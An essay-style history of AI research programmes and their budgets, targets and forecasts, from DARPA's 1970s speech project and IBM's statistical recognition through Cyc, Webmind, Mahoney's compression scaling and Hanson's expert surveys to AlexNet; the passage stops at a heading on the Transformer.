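Reddy thought DARPA's speech understanding programme had succeeded, and called it one of the few examples in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. The steering committee was also satisfied, and reported in *Speech understanding systems* (1977) that Harpy got 91% of whole sentences right. Some other researchers and some DARPA managers believed the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without the planned second five years.

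The dispute arose partly because nobody had settled the details of the test at the start. The goal was to understand "many" speakers with slight tuning for each, and Harpy was tested on three men and two women, with 20 to 30 sentences needed from each for tuning. The rival systems from Bolt, Beranek and Newman and the System Development Corporation missed the target, and a system the corporation developed jointly with the Stanford Research Institute never reached the test. J. C. R. Licklider, who had served on the study group, later said the project met its main objectives but did not produce a conspicuously good device to show people.

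A deeper fault of the target was that its 1,000-word vocabulary was a poor guide to difficulty, which depends mostly on how many words could come next. Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM measured this with a quantity called perplexity. If eight words are equally likely at each point, the perplexity is eight. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, put the perplexity of the DARPA task at 2, against about 7 for IBM's own first task. At a perplexity of 2, an eight-word sentence is a choice among about 2^8 = 256 possibilities. At 7 there are about 5.8 million, and with 1,000 words in any order there are 10^24. Jelinek was recalling events of thirty years before and misremembered the project's length, so the 2 may be too low. Even so, such a restrictive grammar made recognition much easier. Harpy met the written goal, but the goal was a poor measure of progress toward a machine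 that could follow ordinary speech.

### IBM counts words

IBM started its own speech group in 1972, without DARPA money. Jelinek says the company worried that faster computers would leave its customers with nothing more to compute, and somebody suggested that speech would use a lot of computing time.

The group treated a spoken sentence as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. For a recording *A*, the program looks for the string of words *W* that makes this product largest:

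P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of hearing those sounds if someone said those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. IBM estimated both from examples, the second by counting groups of three words in a large body of text.

Suppose the program has to choose between "the ship sailed" and "the chip sailed". The sounds fit "chip" slightly better, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. In the text, "the ship" and "the chip" each occur 500 times. "Sailed" follows "the ship" 20 times, or 4% of the time, and never follows "the chip". A probability of zero would be a mistake, because the program could then never recognise the phrase if somebody did say it. So IBM blended three estimates: how often the word follows the previous two, how often it follows the previous one, and how common it is overall. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a 3% chance of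 "sailed" after "ship" and a 0.01% chance of "sailed" anywhere, the results are:

- ship: 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = about 0.033
- chip: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001

Multiplying by the fit of the sounds gives 0.00066 for "ship" and 0.0000003 for "chip". The counts outweigh the sounds, so "ship" scores about 2,000 times higher than "chip", and the program needs no rule about what ships do.

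Many people found statistical models of language hard to take seriously. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that such a model could not tell a grammatical sentence that nobody had ever said from a jumble of the same words. Models that blend their estimates can do this, but his argument convinced a generation. Liberman quotes a professor at MIT's AI laboratory as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." An IBM linguist told Jelinek not to worry because he would just make a little grammar, but the linguist never made one.

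KubeDojo reports figures from one of Jelinek's later talks that come close to a controlled test of the method. With the same pronunciations, accuracy was 35% when experts estimated the probabilities and 75% when the program estimated them from data. Jelinek used the figures as an illustration and the exact set-up is unclear, but the gap is what one would expect if bad methods had been the obstacle.

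Faster computers mattered as well. James and Janet Baker, who had developed Dragon's approach at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975 and helped build a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary. It took about an hour to decode one sentence on a large IBM computer. The group promised its managers a system that would handle 5,000 words in roughly real time by 1984, and delivered it, although users had to pause between words and train the system to their voices. The Bakers had left IBM in 1979 for an Exxon subsidiary, and they founded Dragon Systems in 1982, after Exxon gave up on speech recognition. In 1997 the company released a program that took continuous dictation with a 23,000-word vocabulary on a desktop computer.

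The main idea behind the 1997 products was therefore already in use in Reddy's laboratory in 1974. Harpy kept Dragon's network but removed the probabilities of moving from one point to the next. It did not need them because it used an artificial grammar, so the 1976 target gave Carnegie Mellon no reason to develop what turned out to be the most important part of Dragon.

### Scoring rival teams on the same test

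DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, and in 1986 its programme manager Charles Wayne began giving every funded team the same task and the same training recordings. A neutral government body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then used an automatic program to score all the teams on unseen test material. Newell's study group had asked for public data in 1971, but the first programme had no such scoring system.

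Wayne's first aim was to reassure sceptics like Pierce. Some researchers complained that frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Soon many were testing their own systems every hour, and groups without funding joined to get the data and compare results. Liberman thinks the greatest benefit was proof of gradual progress, which let DARPA justify steady funding for decades without a product that everybody wanted.

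In 1987 Carnegie Mellon showed Sphinx, which combined statistical learning with Harpy's style of search. Reddy (1989), in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, described it as the first accurate large-vocabulary system for recognising continuous speech from any speaker. Sphinx did not need the 20 to 30 tuning sentences that Harpy needed.

*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) charts the word error rate in these tests from 1988. Teams reduced the error on one task, and the organisers then set a harder one. The tests began with people reading aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary, which grew to 5,000 and then 20,000 words, and moved on to news broadcasts and finally telephone conversations. Comparing the best scores from year to year would hide much of this progress, because the error rate jumped each time the task got harder.

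Conversation was the hardest kind of speech to recognise. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-Sponsored Speech Recognition Research* put the error rate on telephone conversations at 25–30% in 2002, when DARPA launched a programme to cut it fivefold, to 5–6%, by 2007. Microsoft researchers using neural networks reported 5.9%, about the same as professional transcribers, in 2016, about nine years after DARPA's target date.

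Liberman credits the long improvement to very many small changes, without any major breakthrough. Huang and colleagues give more weight to statistical learning and to the data and computing it could use. Both accounts weigh against the claim that the field had run out of ideas in the 1970s, although neither measures how many researchers each gain required.

Shared tests also have a drawback, which is that successful techniques spread quickly and everybody then works on the same ones. A method that scores worse for its first ten years has little chance of surviving a yearly contest. Critics told the National Research Council that DARPA had narrowed the range of approaches and cut back on basic research.

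### Japan's Fifth Generation and the programmes it provoked

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year project on which it spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. The project's engineers chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer deduces answers from them. They planned a machine with many processors that would make between 100 million and a billion deductions a second, and they hoped to build software for it that could converse, translate and interpret pictures.

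By 1992 the project had machines with hundreds of processors, and the fastest reached the lower end of the speed target, but the software did not make comparable progress. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special machine for logic. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of American AI funding, notes that most Western evaluations call the project a failure or at least a poor investment. Roland and Shiman, however, think it contributed substantially to Japan's computing infrastructure.

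Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which ran for five years from 1983. The government put in about £200 million and industry about £150 million. AI was one of four areas, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", alongside chips, software engineering and user interfaces. Alvey required companies to work with each other and with universities, which they did. It also revived the British AI groups that had shrunk after the Lighthill report, but it did not make the British computer industry competitive with the American or Japanese ones. Alvey is weak evidence about AI, because most of the money went to the other three areas and it had no AI target as definite as DARPA's 1,000-word vocabulary.

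The United States responded with Strategic Computing, announced in 1983, for which DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years. The programme tried to develop new chips, faster parallel computers that used them, and better AI to run on those computers, all at the same time. The AI would go into an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles. According to the National Research Council's history, annual federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

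All three applications relied on expert systems, programs that reason from rules taken from specialists. Existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 a second. Writing the rules was slow. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years, so 30,000 at the same rate would have taken more than 1,200. DARPA paid two companies to build general tools to speed this up, and its managers were ready to end both contracts after four years.

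The fast computers arrived, but the expert systems still failed to scale, because adding rules multiplied the combinations to consider and made the systems harder to understand. They also could not handle raw sound or images. Lighthill had predicted a similar result for programs that needed a lot of knowledge.

The vehicle failed in a different way. It weighed eight tons and drove on a test road in Colorado, where its cameras were confused by shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt tracked onto the road and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface. Its computers could handle only small, coarse images in real time. The contractor, Martin Marietta, also had to give a public demonstration at each milestone, and increasingly built whatever would pass the next one. The vehicle's method for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a car park.

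Strategic Computing funded useful work, including parallel computers such as Danny Hillis's Connection Machine and a service that made experimental chips for students and researchers within about two months. DART, a planning program, helped organise the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War. DARPA's director claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of AI spending within months, but he was defending his agency's budget, and the claim may reflect the cost of moving an army more than progress in AI.

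Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected. The review of their book gives more weight to the state of the technology, citing AI's shortage of computing power and its lack of methods that could have used more of it. The second explanation is stronger, because better coordination would not have helped expert systems interpret a road scene.

### A million pieces of common sense

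Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they contained no knowledge outside their specialty. A medical program might lack the information that dead people stay dead, or that a rusty car cannot have measles. He proposed to write down the everyday knowledge that people leave unsaid. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas that American computer companies had set up, partly out of fear of Japanese competition. Lenat expected that after about ten years of entering knowledge by hand, Cyc would have enough to learn the rest by reading.

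In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and held about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements. At $100,000 a person-year, that is about $10 million, which made Cyc one of the cheapest of the five programmes. The staff had written about 10,000 statements per person-year, some 400 times MYCIN's rate, although a common-sense statement is much easier to write than a rule for diagnosing blood infections.

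Cyc got its million statements roughly on schedule but never reached the point of learning mainly by reading. The work moved to a separate company, which kept adding knowledge by hand for decades. Lenat could argue that a million statements were too few, and nobody can rule that out, because the plan never said how Cyc would behave at a million if the idea was sound. That made it hard to show that the project had failed or to learn from it.

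### Ideas, machines or targets

| Programme | Years | Budget | Reached its measurable goal? | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | 1971–76 | $15 million | Yes, though some disputed it | A realistic test |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | about $400 million | Speed yes, software no | A use for fast logic |
| Alvey | 1983–88 | about £350 million | No single AI goal | A definite AI target |
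| Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | $1 billion planned | Computers yes, machine intelligence no | Methods that improved with computing |
| Cyc | from 1984 | about 100 person-years by 1995 | Size yes, learning by reading no | A test of whether the idea worked |

Expert systems stopped improving despite ample money, much faster computers than before and some of the most able people in the field. This is the strongest evidence for the low-hanging-fruit argument, but it shows only that one approach was exhausted. In the same years, and with some of the same DARPA money, speech researchers made steady gains with programs that learned from data.

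Weak hardware mattered most for speech recognition and the self-driving vehicle. The Bakers' speech recognition method took an hour to process a sentence in the 1970s but ran on a desktop computer by 1997. Vision needed even more computation, which 1980s computers could not supply. More research money could hardly have fixed this, because DARPA's budget was tiny compared with that of the chip industry, which was making computers cheaper.

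Badly chosen targets did harm, and the money made it worse. The teams met targets that were easy to state, such as a 1,000-word vocabulary or 100 million deductions a second, but these turned out to have little to do with what anyone wanted. Harpy's designers and Martin Marietta both did what DARPA asked. Wayne's shared tests worked better because the organisers could replace a target once it became too easy, while the contractors of 1971 and 1983 were stuck with theirs for years.

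None of the five programmes aimed directly at AGI. The $15 million spent on speech and the roughly $10 million spent on Cyc produced more lasting ideas, or at least clearer lessons, per dollar than the larger sums did. But that comparison overstates the small projects' advantage, because Strategic Computing paid for computers and training that later researchers used without recording their source, and it also funded some of the speech work that eventually succeeded.

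## Proposals to build general intelligence for a few million dollars, 1998–2012

The big programmes of the 1970s to the 1990s spent well over a billion dollars without aiming directly at AGI, and Marvin Minsky thought the whole field had turned away from it. In a 2003 speech at Boston University, he said AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and his main example was expert systems. He said developers had to start from nothing for each new subject because the programs never accumulated any common sense, and none of them could learn ideas that most children know by the age of three. He named Douglas Lenat as the only researcher who had committed himself to building a full common-sense system. If Minsky was right, the important ideas had yet to be found, and thirty years of slow progress were weak evidence of how hard they were to find.

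Stuart Russell, the textbook author, called this "surprising and disappointing" in the news story that the Kurzweil Library picked up. He thought the previous 15 years had been very exciting, with tremendous progress in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. By then, programs were learning from past transactions to detect credit-card fraud. Another professor, Martha Pollack, complained that people stop calling a program AI as soon as it works.

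But Russell's examples were all narrow AI, and Minsky's complaint was that researchers had stopped working on anything else. Tom Mitchell, who led the field's American association, partly conceded this when he asked what strategy would take researchers from pattern-finding programs to a single autonomous agent. Davies (2005), in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, also agreed with Minsky on this. He worked in AI and had grown dissatisfied that so few colleagues were trying to reproduce human-level intelligence.

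So Minsky was probably right that people had neglected the general problem, but Cyc was a poor example of a neglected idea, because Lenat's team had already spent 19 years on it. The approach Mitchell defended, looking for subtle patterns in huge amounts of data, is much closer than Cyc to the one behind today's chatbots.

### A budget for an artificial toddler

Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, estimated what the neglected work would cost. In October 2010 he had just finished drafting a 900-page book about CogPrime, a design that would run on the open-source AI system OpenCog. On his blog he listed the smallest team he thought could build CogPrime reasonably fast.

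| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI programming | 10 |
| Making the software run efficiently on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Building a virtual world | 5 |
| Computer administration, testing, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Coordination and business | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

He assumed an average cost of $130,000 a person, so salaries and overheads came to $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office brought the annual cost to $5 million, or $25 million over five years. Moving the project to Brazil or China would cut the total to about $13 million, or $10 million with fewer Americans on the team. In Silicon Valley it would cost $35 million.

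The money would pay for an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly when told to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel expected this to take five years, or possibly three, or seven to eight. People would then teach the toddler and build on it. Terry Winograd's program had stacked blocks on request forty years earlier, so the hard parts were building something surprising and continuing to learn afterwards.

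Goertzel justified this price by pointing to a design he had been refining since about 1996. He judged the remaining problems to be about the size of a doctoral thesis. He argued that existing work in narrow AI suggested each part would very likely do roughly what he expected, and that if all the parts worked, the whole system should reach human-level AGI on the computers of the day.

Even if each part of a design is very likely to work, the whole may be unlikely to. Suppose the design has 20 parts, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Goertzel had earlier put his chance of success at 80% within ten years, on $3 million a year. With 20 parts, each would need almost a 99% chance of working to reach that figure. A team can repair or replace a part that fails, so the real odds may be better, but repairs take time and the budget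 allowed five years. A funder also had to believe that working parts would add up to a mind, which nobody had ever seen happen.

Goertzel understood why rich people who liked the project didn't fund it. They would ask an AI expert at the local university, who would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. Or they would read the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted it for 2029, and decide to start thinking about it in 2025. Goertzel concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration startling enough to change people's minds, but he didn't have the money to build one.

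He and his colleagues had already written perhaps 40% of the design, but he noted that 40% of a brain doesn't do 40% of what a brain does. This made the proposal very hard to judge. A sponsor of Harpy could watch its error rate fall from one version to the next, while a sponsor of CogPrime might see little until most of the money had been spent.

### What happened at Webmind

Goertzel had already tried something similar in 1998, when he and five co-founders started Webmind, a New York company that set out to create and sell the first truly intelligent program. A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*.

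In his theory, a mind is a large population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. The company had seed money for only a few months, so it also used parts of the unfinished system to predict financial markets from the news. In 1999 the separate modules for reasoning, language and learning began to work together, and the team thought it was close to its goal. Then the system became too complex for its code, and programmers in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 the team again thought it was close.

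Version 0.5, which the team completed at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together on many machines. It had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. The slowness also made it harder to find settings that worked, because that took many experiments. Webmind (2001) had scheduled the finished system, with human-level intelligence, for mid-2002. But an overseas investor pulled out, much of the money meant to replace that investment fell through, and the company closed in April 2001.

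Moravec's account of computing power fits this well. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a program that is 300 times too slow will run fast enough in about 12 years. Goertzel hoped to reach that speed sooner through better programming. One engineer had just rewritten the most important parts of 750,000 lines of code in about 5,000 lines of a faster language, and the team expected its planned changes to speed up the system by several factors of ten. The company closed before anyone found out whether a fast Webmind would learn anything. Its failure therefore doesn't refute the design, but it casts doubt on Goertzel's sense of how close he was.

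Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the lack of a product that people wanted to buy. He also wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as companies that design new chips sometimes do. His 2010 budget also covered five years and came to 165 person-years, this time with no market predictor to sell. Webmind had put at most about 135 person-years into AGI, as its AGI team grew from a handful of people to 45 over three years.

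People invested in Webmind for reasons that had little to do with its design. A partner at its first venture-capital firm pitched it as a wonderful investment for cocktail parties, because the investor would be rich if the company succeeded and could talk about having been part of an interesting swindle if it failed. Goertzel thought only a few of his backers understood how hard the task was.

In June 2001 about a dozen former employees regrouped to sell software for analysing genes and proteins (Goertzel, 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience Business Plan Executive Summary*). Another company, Novamente, kept working on the general design, funded by commercial projects. Its customers' needs largely determined which 40% of the design it built, and Goertzel said he would have chosen different parts for AGI. By 2010 OpenCog had the prospect of funding for a handful of people for two years.

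No AGI toddler had appeared by 2015, or by 2018, the end of even his slower estimate. This doesn't test the $25 million budget either, because he was working with a small fraction of the team. Others in the field didn't have much more money. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) surveyed AGI projects and found that most were small or medium-sized. The four largest included DeepMind, which Google had bought, and Blue Brain, an academic project in Lausanne.

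The hardware budget may have been the weakest part of the plan. After salaries, Goertzel had about $700,000 a year for both hardware and the office. *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today*, a 2008 message to the AGI mailing list, priced servers for teams using OpenCog. Memory was cheaper than expected, but the speed of moving data between memory and processors would still greatly limit any moderately funded project.

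### Mahoney's logarithm and the quadrillion dollars

Matt Mahoney, who had told the same mailing list in 2008 that the low-hanging fruit was gone, measured intelligence by how accurately a program predicts text. This gave him a way to measure how much computing matters. Compression programs provide a convenient test, because a program that predicts the next character well can store it in fewer bits. If the program gives a character a probability of one half, storing it takes one bit, and if it gives a probability of one eighth, storing it takes three.

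From 2006, Mahoney tested thousands of versions of about 200 compression programs on the same billion bytes of text. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of computing time and memory, so each tenfold increase brought about the same gain. For example, if a program scored 60 with 1,000 operations per byte and 65 with 10,000, it would score about 70 with 100,000 and 75 with a million.

This is a law of diminishing returns, but it doesn't depend on researchers running out of ideas, and it allows steady progress. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, a laboratory with a level budget gains five points every five years. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on computing reaches the same level five years sooner.

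Mahoney estimated that human-level prediction would take about 10^14 operations per character and 10^13 bits of memory, assuming that people use a tenth of the brain for language. The tests used up to a million operations per byte and 32 gigabytes of memory, or about 2.6 × 10^11 bits. That memory was within a factor of 40 of the target, but the computing was short by a factor of 100 million. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, closing that gap on a level budget would take 40 years. The trend would also have to hold over eight more factors of ten, and Mahoney had observed it over only six.

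Mahoney compared the best of these programs' grasp of language to a toddler's, and thought they lacked the grammar to follow mathematics or complicated sentences. They used small neural networks, and people had supplied some of their knowledge, such as lists that put "monday" next to "tuesday". A better method could therefore make them more accurate with the same amount of computing. Mahoney had found one such improvement. Until about 2003, the best compressors looked for the longest earlier match to the current text, but neural methods then overtook them.

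Mahoney also estimated that automating all human labour with AGI would probably cost $1 quadrillion, roughly ten years of the whole world's output. This is vastly more than Goertzel's $25 million, but it covers several billion human-level intelligences. Divided among five billion, it comes to $200,000 each, which is a year and a half of pay and overheads for one member of Goertzel's team.

The two estimates therefore don't contradict each other, since $25 million could be enough for the first AGI even if replacing the world's workers took another $1 quadrillion. The first AGI needs research and enough hardware to run one copy, while replacing the workers needs hardware for billions of copies and comparatively little further research. The logarithm did count against Goertzel, however. If intelligence depended mainly on computing, as Mahoney's results suggested, Goertzel's budget had its priorities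 reversed, because more than 85% of the money would have gone to people.

### Does it matter that Google hadn't done it?

Mahoney's other argument in 2008 was that Google and Microsoft had the motive and the billions, so perhaps the problem really was hard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *California Dreamin'*, Google spent $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007. Goertzel's $5 million a year would have been about a quarter of one per cent of that. *blog bit*, a 2008 message to OpenCog's developers, passed on a report that Microsoft might buy Powerset, a company trying to build a search engine that understood meaning. The reported price was about $100 million, four times that of Goertzel's whole project.

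How much we can learn from their failure to build AGI depends on how likely they were to succeed if it was possible. Suppose someone starts by giving even odds that AGI is cheap to build. A rich company would have had some chance of building it by 2008 if it is cheap, and none if it is expensive. Learning that nobody has built it should then lower that person's odds that it is cheap.

| Chance that a company would have built a cheap AGI by 2008 | Chance that AGI is cheap, before and after learning that nobody built it |
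|---|---|
| 90% | from 50% to 9% |
| 50% | from 50% to 33% |
| 10% | from 50% to 47% |

If companies were trying hard, their failure should convince almost anyone. If they were hardly trying, it shows next to nothing.

This kind of reasoning works for Webmind's own market predictor. If a simple program could beat the financial markets, thousands of well-paid people would have had a reason to find it and could have checked every day whether it worked. Goertzel found the predictor almost impossible to sell because potential buyers had met so many frauds and so many clever people who were fooling themselves. Their suspicion was reasonable even though they knew nothing about his software.

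With AGI, by contrast, the payoff was distant and nobody could easily check whether a design was any good. In early 2007 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, said in a talk that some people at the company were really trying to build AI, but that "very very few people are working on this". He guessed that it would take a lot of computation and not much cleverness, because human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than an operating system. Mahoney agreed at the time that Google had the money, brains, computing power and motivation to solve AI. Nineteen months later he took the same facts as a sign that the problem might be hard, though far too little time had passed to justify the change.

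Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, gives some evidence about how hard Google was trying to build AGI. He gave a talk there that spring, and Peter Norvig, the director of research, introduced him with a joke. Norvig said that Page had asked whether the company should be working on human-level AI, so he had extended the project-planning software to 2030 and scheduled it for then. Within an hour, someone had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Goertzel looked for signs of a serious AGI project and found none, though he acknowledged that the staff could have been hiding one.

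One visit and a joke are limited evidence, but they fit Page's remark that very few people were working on it, and they put the companies nearer the bottom row of the table than the top. Mahoney's inference from the companies' inaction was therefore weak, though his conclusion that no modest sum would buy AGI could still be right for other reasons.

Goertzel also predicted that Google's approach, which relied on great programmers and masses of data, would not lead to AGI, because AGI was a deep conceptual problem about how thinking works. He expected Google to buy an AGI rather than build one, if it ever got one. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was a step in that direction. His first prediction did much worse, since great programming and masses of data, with far more computing, have produced the most general AI programs so far.

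Big companies still left promising work undone long after 2008. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) quotes an estimate that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Any of them could have spent $1 billion on a version of GPT, OpenAI's text-predicting program, that was 100 times larger. The writer thought they lacked only executives who saw language programs as a business. The idea behind such a project is that intelligence is simple learning units at a large enough scale. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes this as an old idea that a few pioneers had held. All three companies later put billions of dollars into programs of this kind. By Mahoney's argument, larger language models would have looked like a bad idea in 2020.

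### Asking experts how far they had come

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, tried to estimate directly how fast the field was progressing. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI that he had attended as a researcher. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges thought that 26.7% of its sentences were true and that 7.9% described something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) called this impressive for such a hard problem.

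He then asked how far his area had come in 20 years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He guessed 5–10%, and a few others with long experience roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question. He told them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because a field defined by its later successes would always seem to have done well.

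| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | no answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | no answer |
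| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Satisfying many constraints at once | already past human level | no answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robots that grasp objects | under 1% | faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Reasoning with constraints | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | AI in general | 5% | no answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysing large data sets | 5% | faster |
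| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Satisfying many constraints at once | already past human level | no answer |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | under 0.5% | no answer |

Twelve of the 15 answers are 10% or less. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) states that only one person had seen progress speed up, which was true when the page first appeared. By 2017, four of the nine people who answered that question had reported a speedup, all of them in 2014 or later. Kelley thought it had begun two or three years earlier, and Kautz and Legault both placed it within the previous five years. So some experts were already reporting faster progress, though few of them would have wanted to base a forecast on it.

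Hanson based a forecast on the slow answers. If 20 years of work covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the rest would take another 180 years at the same rate, or 380 years if they covered only 5%. He concluded that at current rates human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts reports that he sees intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. On that view it makes sense to ask about each subfield, because human-level AI can't arrive before most of them reach human level.

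AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) made the same calculation for Hanson's answers and for a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

| People asked | Median time to human-level AI, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–17 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38 people) | 86 years |
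| 2016 survey, everyone (107 answers) | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 years |

The more experience people had, the further away human-level AI seemed to them. Experience may have made them more cautious. But the same pattern would appear if progress had recently sped up, as 67% of the people in the 2016 survey said it had. Suppose a field covered 3% of the distance in 15 years and another 7% in the next five. Someone who was there throughout would correctly recall 10% in 20 years and, at that rate, expect the remaining 90% to take 180 years. Someone who arrived five years ago would correctly recall 7% in five years and expect the rest to take about 64 years.

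A deeper problem with Hanson's method is that it treats progress as a straight line. A computer that starts at 1,000 MIPS and doubles in speed every 18 months reaches 10 million MIPS after about 20 years. If human level is Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, the computer is then 10% of the way there, and Hanson's method predicts that the rest will take another 180 years, although it would take only about five.

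Progress in AI depends on more than computing speed, and nobody knows how experts turn their impressions into a percentage. But computing grew enormously during the experts' 20 years. If researchers had about a thousand times as much at the end as at the beginning, 372 more years at that rate would multiply computing by about 10^56. Nobody could ever build AI if it needed anything like that much, and evolution produced human intelligence with far less. So the percentages probably rise slowly at first and quickly near the end, and the method greatly overestimates the time left.

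The people trying to build AGI were much more hopeful. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people who had attended the AGI conference in 2009. Even without new funding, 42% expected a program that could pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, and 38%, one person fewer, expected a program with the abilities of an eight- or nine-year-old in the same period. People who give up other careers to work on AGI are likely to think it is close. Programs did learn to pass for people in short text conversations within those twenty years, but they came from companies that trained very large networks, not from projects like Goertzel's.

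Hanson's forecast did much worse. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's models gained 30 points on the framework of ten cognitive domains. Hanson used a different measure, but 30 points in two years is far more than 5–10% in twenty. Chatbots can now write accurate descriptions of ordinary videos, a task the best program he saw in 2012 got right about a quarter of the time. Robots have improved much less, as Dollar's answer suggested they would.

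*The AI Progress Paradox* describes a more recent habit of predicting that AI won't do something for a long time, shortly before it does. But the essay also warns that milestones can mislead, and it still predicted that AGI would take decades. A test that seemed to require general intelligence in 2012 may turn out to need only some of it, so the experts may also have underestimated how much more progress AGI required.

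Hanson also guessed in 2012 that the field would move no more than twice as fast even with exactly the right mix of theory, applications, general work and specific work. Minsky and Goertzel thought choosing better problems would make an enormous difference. Hanson may have been right about the people and budgets of 2012, but his experts could only report how fast the field had moved with the effort and computers it had at the time.

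## Deep learning: old ideas and rising budgets, 2012–2026

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most AI researchers soon changed what they worked on. The network descended from the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt had described 54 years earlier. Over the next 14 years, researchers added a few new ideas and made the networks, their training data and their budgets thousands of times larger.

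### Training more than one layer

Rosenblatt's perceptron adjusted only its last set of weights, because nobody knew how to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, does this by working backwards from the output.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, giving 6 when the right answer is 5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the answer by 0.03, because the second weight triples the change, while raising the second weight by 0.01 would raise it by only 0.02. The first weight has more influence, so it gets the larger correction. If the program lowers the first weight by 0.15 and the second by 0.10, the answer falls to 1.85 × 2.90, or about 5.4.

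In a large network, the program multiplies the influences along each path and adds up the products. One backward pass gives the influence of every weight and takes about as much computation as calculating the network's output a few times. This method wouldn't have worked with Rosenblatt's units, which were either on or off, because a small change usually doesn't affect the output of such a unit. The networks of 1986 had units whose output rose smoothly.

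LeCun's digit reader used backpropagation in 1989. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used it again at the University of Toronto for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. AlexNet missed 15.3% of the pictures, and the next best team missed 26.2%.

| | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
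|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | 9,760 | about 60 million |
| Training examples | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Machine | one workstation | two graphics cards |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

Krizhevsky's team used simpler units, which trained several times faster, and switched off random units during training. Karpathy later added both changes to the 1989 network, and they helped a little. Most of the difference was data and compute. The photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built by paying people online to label pictures from the web. The graphics cards were made for video games and could do many multiplications at once.

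### The Transformer and GPT-3

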